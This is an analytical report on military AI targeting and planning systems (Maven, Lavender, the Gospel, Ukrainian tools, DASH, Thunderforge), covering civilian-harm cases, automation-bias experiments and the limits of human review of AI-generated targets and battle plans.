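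CNN's reporting also points to human decisions. Three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

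This is hard to fit with the Los Angeles Times account, in which staff relied on Maven to warn them about old data. Either the warnings appeared somewhere those staff did not look, or the staff who wanted warnings were not the commanders who ignored them. Better software would help prevent another Minab if the warnings never reached the people checking targets, but more warnings would not help if commanders saw them and went ahead anyway.

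The evidence so far suggests that the school was on the list because of the database, and that the rush and the staff cuts removed checks that might have taken it off. Maven most likely contributed by shortening the time for checking and giving some staff false confidence. This account is weakened by its reliance on anonymous officials for nearly all of its details. The Straits Times also lists overuse of AI among the causes, but this is not separate confirmation, because it cites a Bloomberg investigation that also appears to be the source of the Los Angeles Times article.

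### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The main accounts of Israel's systems are by journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024 he described Lavender, which marks people.

The Gospel let the Israeli army keep finding targets for much longer than in earlier wars. In those wars, the air force could attack 100 to 200 targets a day until it had none of military value left, Airwars notes, citing +972. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system introduced by 2021 produced 100 in a single day. Sources told +972 that an operator reviewed the AI's recommendations only briefly before a strike.

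Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham how Lavender worked. The software learned patterns in surveillance data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as which messaging groups they belonged to and how often they changed phones. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched those patterns. Officers chose a cut-off, and the software marked everyone above it. The number of people marked depended on the cut-off and peaked at as many as 37,000 early in the war.

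About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were linked to the armed groups. According to the officers, the army then approved broad use of the list. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, and aircraft often bombed him there. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant.

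The officers described one mistake in every ten people marked. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no link to the groups. Some were police officers, relatives of militants or people who had inherited a militant's phone. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, calls this error rate a 10 per cent false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of innocent people whom a system marks. In a population of more than two million, that would mean well over 100,000 wrong names.

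At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list of 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. Twenty seconds is too short to look at the evidence against anyone, so the approval could catch a target of the wrong sex but very little else. No figure has been published for how many people on the list the army attacked.

The Israeli army rejected much of this. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that it weighed civilian harm for every strike.

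Parts of the denial are hard to accept. In February 2023, a senior officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told a conference in Tel Aviv that the unit had used machine learning in the 2021 Gaza war to find Hamas members who resembled known ones. The officer stressed that people made the decisions. In November 2023, the army's website described the Gospel as a way to produce targets at a fast pace. The army has therefore acknowledged both techniques, and the dispute is about how much it checked recommendations before striking.

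Later reporting has not settled that dispute. In February 2025 the Associated Press found that the Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the war. Much of this use was to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which staff could then check against Israel's own targeting systems. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead.

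Named fighters were about 17 per cent of the total. The army disputed the figures, and the database would have left out unnamed fighters. Even so, the gap is much larger than Lavender's reported error rate could explain. Most civilians probably died because of where and how the army attacked, including its bombing of homes, and not because the software picked the wrong person. Outsiders have not seen Lavender's list or the approval records, which they would need to test the officers' account.

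### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has mainly used AI to combine information from many sources. Its Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on one map, much as Maven does. Palantir began working with the government in 2022, after its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv. Its software analyses satellite imagery, drone footage and ground reports and offers commanders options. Karp told Reuters in February 2023 that the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". He had a commercial interest in the claim, and Ukraine has published nothing that would let others check it. Other companies supply narrower tools, such as Clearview AI's face recognition, which Ukrainian officials have used to identify Russian soldiers.

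The Ukrainian defence ministry also has its own video software, Avengers. In 2024 the ministry said Avengers was detecting up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though a tank filmed by several drones could be counted more than once. The non-profit system OCHI collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews and had stored two million hours of it by late 2024. Developers want this footage as training data because few other armies have video of real camouflaged vehicles under attack.

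Camouflage is still a serious problem. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting missed more than half of the targets because they were hidden. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The models have probably improved since, but error rates like these help explain why Ukrainian crews would rather have software suggest a target than attack on its own.

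Russian forces use drones for up to 80 per cent of their fire missions and hit about 300 targets a day, according to a Russian drone command officer cited by CSIS. That daily total is close to the American one in Iran in late March, though a Russian target may be a single vehicle and an American one a whole headquarters. The officer did not say how many of the strikes involved AI. The Glaz/Groza artillery program has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes.

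Russian developers run foreign language models on closed military networks, and for image recognition they adapt YOLO, a family of freely available object-detection models. Because these models are open, no foreign supplier can switch them off, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon nearly shut down part of Maven. In 2025 the Russian military began systematically collecting drone video, operators' control data and strike results, and linking them to individual pilots. It can use these records to train new models and evaluate the pilots.

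In Ukraine, the best-documented harm to civilians from drones has involved human operators. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian drone crews in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on camera, killing nearly 150 people. Because these attacks were deliberate, better target recognition would not have prevented them.

### How the three wars compare

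The best evidence of an AI-related failure comes from Iran, even though AI probably did not cause the original error there. The allegations about Gaza describe AI being used against people on a far larger scale, and they come from several insiders whom the army contradicts. There are many claims about AI's technical performance in Ukraine, but no public investigation of a strike that went wrong because of AI. The casualty figures below include everyone the sources count, because nobody can separate out the deaths in which AI played a part.

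| War | Reported scale | Quality of evidence | Known civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | More than 13,000 American targets in 38 days, with AI's share unknown | Official confirmation of AI use; unnamed officials on Maven and Minab; satellite images and UN findings on the school | More than 150 dead at Minab; more than 1,100 civilian deaths across Iran by 4 March, according to the rights group HRANA |
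| Gaza, from 2023 | Up to 37,000 people marked by Lavender; 11,000 targets struck in 23 days | Six intelligence officers on Lavender; partial official confirmation of the techniques; a denial of how the army used them | More than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month, according to Airwars |
| Ukraine and Russia, from 2022 | Up to 12,000 Ukrainian detections a week; about 300 Russian targets hit a day, with or without AI | Mostly claims by armies and companies; Russian journals and Telegram channels | Heavy civilian casualties from drones, but no documented case that investigators have traced to an AI error |

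## Do people really check what the system proposes?

Armies that use AI targeting say a human makes the final decision, but none has published figures on how often its staff reject what the software proposes. Experiments have had mixed results. In one, civilians usually deferred to a machine that contradicted them at random. In others, soldiers and cadets were no quicker to trust software than to trust a human adviser. None of the experiments reproduced weeks of work on a long target list, when staff seem most likely to stop checking carefully.

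### What "a human decides" can mean

In the case of the imaginary missile launcher, the software might list several ways to strike it and let an officer choose. It might propose one strike, which goes ahead only if the officer approves. Or it might start the strike by itself and give the officer a minute to cancel. An army could call any of these a human decision. But if the officer is busy or distracted and does nothing, a strike that needs approval won't happen, while one the software has already started will.

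*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a study of AI law and technology, defines the usual terms for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall results. Public accounts of Maven describe people as being in the loop.

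Choosing from a list gives an officer less control than it may seem, because the software has already decided what goes on the list. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence website, calls this problem the triage trap. It distinguishes the trap from automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, without enough checking. In the triage trap, some of the alternatives never reach the screen. The article attributes this more to institutions than to software, because commanders who reward speed and apparent certainty will get tools that narrow the choice early. Experiments have mostly measured automation bias, so they provide little evidence about the triage trap.

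### The arithmetic of attention

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Katrina Manson's finding that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Ten people on duty around the clock provide 240 person-hours a day. Divided equally, that is 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets and under three minutes at 5,000. In Iran, American forces hit far fewer than Maven's capacity, averaging about 330 targets a day after the first day.

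| Targets a day | Time per target, 10 people on duty | Time per target, 50 people on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 44 minutes | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

A reviewer with 14 minutes could read a target's record and compare a recent satellite image with an older one, while three minutes would probably be enough to read a summary. If two people had to examine every target, each would have half as long per target.

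The real figures are different, partly because staff prepare many targets long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists for possible conflicts. Military lawyers can scrutinise the lists, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A target may therefore have had many hours of attention, even if it gets only minutes on the last day.

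Staff can also divide their time unequally. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets come from old lists and need only five minutes each. That takes 75 hours and leaves 165 hours for the 100 new targets, or 99 minutes each. This is sensible if the old records are right, but the error at Minab came from an old record.

In a March 2026 interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Shyam Sankar of Palantir said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, his figures suggest that the working time spent on each target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to 2.4 minutes.

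The comparison, like Sankar's claim about planning 1,000 strikes in four hours, may leave out the intelligence work behind each target. Neither the 2003 figure nor the new one shows how long anyone spent checking whether a target was the right one.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task had about 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked ordinary adults to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their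 answer.

People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. These rates do not measure how often AI misled people, because some switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

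A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did measure that. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test, and the study compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice and the civilians in 9 per cent. The AI was right in roughly half of those trials, so it could not have misled anyone in them. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

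The cadets also paid more attention to how good the adviser was supposed to be. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain this, but they did not test the training. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part, and the civilians had done the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

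Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted bad advice. This figure probably overstates distrust, because anyone who kept their first answer counted as rejecting the advice. The number of trials suggests that this included people whose first answer was already right.

A much larger military study found clearer signs of distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its two experiments included 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence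 officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But the study compared approval rates by source, and someone can approve fewer strikes without being better at telling a wrong target from a right one. Shereshevsky also warns that it is a single study with clear limits.

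In an Australian experiment, the AI made no detectable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short video clips each and asked them to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. The person in the clip might be holding a rifle or a camera, for example, and on-screen labels named the objects correctly, named them wrongly or were absent. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

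People did much worse when they could not check for themselves. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 civilians in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and it gave them an opinion that was random.

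When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 per cent online. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept it. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the memory task to resemble real targeting. But unlike the Australian trainees, who could see the rifle, an officer with only a label and a summary may be nearly as unsure as these participants were.

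Time pressure probably makes this worse. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in a student newspaper, cites Wharton business school research in which users followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would defer to it, which would turn an even chance into three in four. The users were civilians and the account is second-hand, but the finding is directly relevant to a cell with three minutes for each target.

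Advice can also change people's moral choices. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer only because they were asked again.

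### What reduces the problem?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Staff can record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation and explain in writing why they agree or disagree with it. Their workload can leave them time to think, and someone else can audit a sample of their approvals. Holbrook and colleagues also recommend a period of deliberation before the AI gives its recommendation, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust.

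However, making people answer first is not enough. Holbrook's participants did so and still gave way to the system most of the time, as did some participants in the aircraft experiments. A first answer probably helps only when the person had enough evidence and time to believe it. Detailed information is also an uncertain remedy, because the Israeli study found that it made people more willing to approve the AI's strikes, which helps only if the strikes are right.

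People may check software less carefully when it is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Officers seem to want some control over AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when international bodies oversaw it. But these are stated attitudes, and people can favour control in a questionnaire and still approve targets without checking them.

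### Has review become a rubber stamp?

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little indication of why the software had flagged them. This is one person's story, but it suggests that trust can grow with use in a way a short experiment would miss.

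Several critics make the general argument that people may not properly check what AI systems propose. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgement becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, says that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports researchers' concern that officers who leave the analysis to software for long enough will lose the skill to catch its mistakes.

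The best-known example is the 20-second approvals that officers described in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that account was probably wrong and that Lavender's output reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

An incident from the Iran war supports both sides of the dispute. According to CNN's reporting, as retold in Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026), an intelligence assessment reported that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear-related material to Iran. American personnel were preparing to board it when an analyst at Special Operations Command went back to the underlying work and found that an AI chatbot had misclassified the cargo. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the case shows the limits of relying on a human in the loop. The review worked, but only at the last moment, after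 the false claim had set an operation in motion. It worked because the analyst checked the evidence behind the report, which on its own gave readers no reason to object.

Defenders of the software can reply that people also make terrible mistakes when they work without it or ignore it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. In the Pentagon's 2024 tests, human analysts misidentified about one object in six. Albergotti argues that AI might have found clues that people missed at Minab, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. Horowitz and Kahn, however, point to two Patriot missile accidents in 2003, which killed three people after automated identification failed and crews followed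 a practice of relying on the automatic settings.

The more interesting defence is that faster sorting frees time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven's team, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data. If software halved that, they could spend more than 51 hours in every 100 on analysis instead of three, about 17 times as long on the same targets. But commanders decide how to use the time saved, and they could instead have staff prepare nearly twice as many targets and analyse each one no more than before.

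In Iran the emphasis was on speed, and RUSI judged that the degree of human oversight there "remains unclear". Shereshevsky expects armies to use the extra capacity to attack more targets. Armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they could not attack everything, and software that produces 50 targets a day removes that limit. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that even perfect checking would not prevent much greater destruction.

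There is also no good evidence yet that the time saved protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early American use of the system in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the system was introduced and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise does not show that the software caused the harm, but it counts against any claim that faster sorting alone makes strikes more careful.

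### What records would settle it?

A published figure for how often operators reject proposals would be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 50. A careless one who rejected 50 at random would have the same rejection rate but catch only two or three of the wrong ones. A very low rate could mean that the software makes few mistakes or that operators aren't checking its proposals.

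Armies could test whether reviewers really check proposals by secretly adding some that they know to be wrong, such as a school labeled as a military target, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with false images of weapons. The test would have to run during long shifts and at different speeds, to show whether reviewers catch fewer errors with three minutes per target than with 14.

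Armies could also publish how long staff spent on each approval, separately for old and new targets, and compare the errors found after strikes with those of units that worked without AI. These records would not show which options the software left off the list, so auditors would need to use the raw intelligence from a sample of cases to work out what else an officer could have chosen.

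## Can AI simulate a battle well enough to plan one?

AI can write battle plans much faster than a military staff can, and in one US Air Force experiment the best tool's plans were workable about twice as often as people's. Nobody has shown publicly that AI can forecast which plan would win. The trials measured the tools' speed and whether their plans were workable, and none compared a forecast with a real battle. Any forecast also depends on intelligence about the enemy. In a simple model of combat, underestimating the enemy by about a seventh is enough to turn a predicted victory into a defeat.

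### From intelligence to a forecast

Suppose a commander must cross a river by a northern or a southern bridge and defeat the force on the far bank. Planning this with a simulation takes four steps.

1. The staff sets the starting position. They enter the place, type and strength of every unit they know about on both sides, using the latest drone video, radar images and intercepted signals.
2. The simulation plays the fight forward. Every few simulated minutes it moves the units, works out which of them can hit each other, and subtracts losses, fuel and ammunition. Shots sometimes miss, so it fights each plan hundreds or thousands of times with different luck.
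3. The software scores the options. The northern crossing might succeed in 80 per cent of the runs and the southern one in 65 per cent, with fewer vehicles lost in the south.
4. A planner chooses an option, changes it or asks for another. When new intelligence arrives, the staff can update the starting position and run everything again.

A language model can help before, during and after a simulated battle. Beforehand, it can write the courses of action and turn them into orders for each unit. During the battle, it can play the enemy commander, reacting when the attackers head for the southern bridge. Afterwards, it can summarize thousands of results in a page. Ordinary simulation software uses fixed rules and tables of measured performance to calculate the rest, such as whether a shell hits a tank or how far a battalion can drive on its fuel. A planner who simply asks a language model how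 the crossing would go will get a plausible story that isn't based on any calculation, unless the model has run a simulation.

Each of the three jobs can go wrong. The model may write five versions of the same plan. It may play an enemy that is more predictable or more aggressive than the real one, and researchers have tested for these two problems in separate wargames. Its summary may leave out the few runs in which the bridge collapsed with a battalion on it.

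### How a small intelligence error reverses the result

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a model of combat simple enough to work out by hand. Two forces, Blue and Red, can all fire at each other, so each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If B and R are the numbers of soldiers still fighting, and every soldier on both sides has the same effectiveness k, then:

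dB/dt = −kR and dR/dt = −kB

B² and R² therefore fall at the same rate, 2kBR. This gives Lanchester's square law, which states that B² − R² stays constant until one side has nobody left.

Suppose Blue has 1,000 soldiers and its intelligence staff estimates that Red has 900. The difference between the squares of these numbers is 1,000,000 − 810,000 = 190,000. When Red reaches zero, Blue has about 436 soldiers left, which is the square root of 190,000.

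If Red really has 1,050 soldiers, only about 17 per cent more than the estimate, the difference is 1,102,500 − 1,000,000 = 102,500 in Red's favour. Red then wins and keeps about 320 soldiers, while Blue loses everyone.

| Red's real strength | Winner | Survivors on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| 810 | Blue | 586 |
| 900 (the estimate) | Blue | 436 |
| 990 | Blue | 141 |
| 1,050 | Red | 320 |

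Running the simulation more often does not reveal this error. If every run starts with 900 Red soldiers, 10,000 runs with different luck will all give results close to 436. The planner also has to vary the estimate. Even then, a planner who trusts the estimate to within 10 per cent will test strengths from 810 to 990 and see Blue win every time. If the planner allows for anything from 800 to 1,100, with each number equally likely, Blue wins only about two-thirds of the time. Fast simulation is useful because it lets a staff test more of its assumptions.

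Troop numbers are also among the easier things to estimate. Effectiveness is harder, because a satellite image shows little about training or morale. If each Red soldier were 25 per cent more effective than each Blue one, Red's 900 would beat Blue's 1,000 and have 100 left. Real forces usually retreat long before the last soldier falls, and Lanchester's model leaves out terrain, supplies and surprise. A detailed simulation includes some of these, but each one needs its own estimate, which can also be wrong.

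### COA-GPT, an early test

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo plan a river crossing. They gave it a mission, the position of every unit and short extracts from army doctrine. The model had to give one order to each of 16 friendly units so that they crossed by any of four bridges, destroyed 17 enemy units and took an objective on the other side. The researchers then ran the plan in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

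Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times in simulation. A plan earned ten points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for every friendly unit destroyed or sent back over a bridge. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems built for the same scenario, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT needed no training on the scenario and wrote its plans in seconds.

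Its plans lost more friendly units than those of any other method. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit received one order at the start and followed it to the end, while the human expert and the older AI systems could react as the fight went on. The scoring also treated losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit as an even trade, which many commanders would not accept.

The enemy was very simple. Red's ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, and its one aviation unit flew the same patrol each time. A plan that beats a defender who never adapts might fail against one who blows up a bridge. StarCraft II is also mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give nearly the same result, and the 50 runs were closer to a test of five plans. The human feedback was the same two scripted instructions each time, one of which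 was to send the friendly aviation against the enemy's. Some of the improvement after feedback therefore came from people who knew the scenario.

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4 Turbo, so a current one would probably write better plans, but it would not make this simulated enemy more realistic.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the Air Force ran larger tests in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from companies, watched military battle managers at work, had two weeks or less to build a tool, and then compared its results with those of people working without it. Each round covered a different part of planning.

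| Round | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out what can be done about a given unit, from attack to rescue | Decisions seven times as fast, with three times as many valid solutions | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Similar to people's in the official account, but a general said some options were not fully workable |
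| DASH 3, September | Write courses of action for mixed problems in the air, at sea and in space | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

The first round's results come from an Air Force news article, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The battle managers worked on similar scenarios, first without the software and then with it, so practice may explain a small part of the sevenfold gain but is unlikely to explain all of it.

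Accounts of the second round disagree about how good the software's plans were. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But a general on the project told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Both accounts can be true, since people also propose plans that wouldn't work. But a reviewer could easily miss this sort of error, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target would all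 look right.

The number of options makes checking harder. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. The official article also describes a case in which 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and one change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, staff would have to find 1,800 bad ones. A second program could reject obvious failures, such as using an infrared weapon under cloud, but it would catch only mistakes that someone had anticipated.

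Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the most impressive comparison came in the third round, when the best tool's options were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent for American, Canadian and British operators working by hand. The Air Force saw no hallucinations, or made-up answers, from the models.

Several conditions of the experiment made the software look better. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems to solve under pressure in an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but people forgot parts of it. The company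 with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. The data were unclassified stand-ins for real performance figures, and the organisers announced the effects of weather themselves because the simulation could not fully include them.

The comparison also sets the best of seven software teams against typical human performance. The Air Force's published results do not include the other six teams' scores, so readers cannot tell whether 97 per cent was normal or exceptional. Even so, a tool that can draw on every page of a briefing has an advantage, since staffs in a crisis also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read. One participant called some of the AI's answers "80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

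Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. The experiment did not test whether the plans would have won.

A further round in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and included sudden changes to the rules of engagement. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the software could assess each trial as it happened, but gives no figures for speed or quality. Ohlund said the project was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to those of war, but it is harder to say what percentage of the answers are right.

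### Thunderforge and the Pentagon's new programmes

Thunderforge is meant for whole campaigns, whereas DASH tested tactical problems that take minutes. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, hired the AI company Scale AI to build Thunderforge with Anduril and Microsoft. Defense One (2025) reported that it was to combine language models, simulations and wargames that include AI agents. The first users were the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop (2025), they were to use it to develop campaigns, divide resources across a region and make strategic assessments.

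The Indo-Pacific command then took its work on Thunderforge into Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* quotes an official at the command saying it was the first time they had used online AI tools for this. No results from the exercise seem to be public.

The only measured result linked to Thunderforge comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), an October news summary of an item about a Scale AI eBook. Planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, and their work was as good as or better than that of control groups. Mission analysis is when a staff works out what its orders require, before it writes courses of action. The summary attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization", and Scale AI has a product to sell, so the figure should be treated with some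 caution. The gain is also much smaller than those in DASH, perhaps because people still had to read, discuss and write, as they do in a real headquarters.

According to the same item, AI agents can build a scenario in hours, a job that usually takes specialists weeks of coding. If so, a headquarters could simulate the situation it faces this week instead of relying on a scenario written last year. But the agent would also choose some of the scenario's assumptions, such as how fast a unit moves at night, and a planner in a hurry may never see them.

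In January, ten months after the contract, Scale AI's Tadross and Jonker (2026) were still describing the simulations as a future feature. They wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test a plan. They present this as a replacement for the current process, in which a plan can need two years of work and may already be out of date when it is finished.

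In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that includes two related projects. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Ender's Foundry is to speed up simulation and feed its results back to the people who develop and use new systems. Each had six months to give its users a first demonstration.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and, within seconds, give a commander options based on what they find. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The agents are to work inside systems such as Maven. CSIS reports that Maven's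 language models can already help analysts develop courses of action. At the launch, officials promised rigorous testing, so it had not yet happened.

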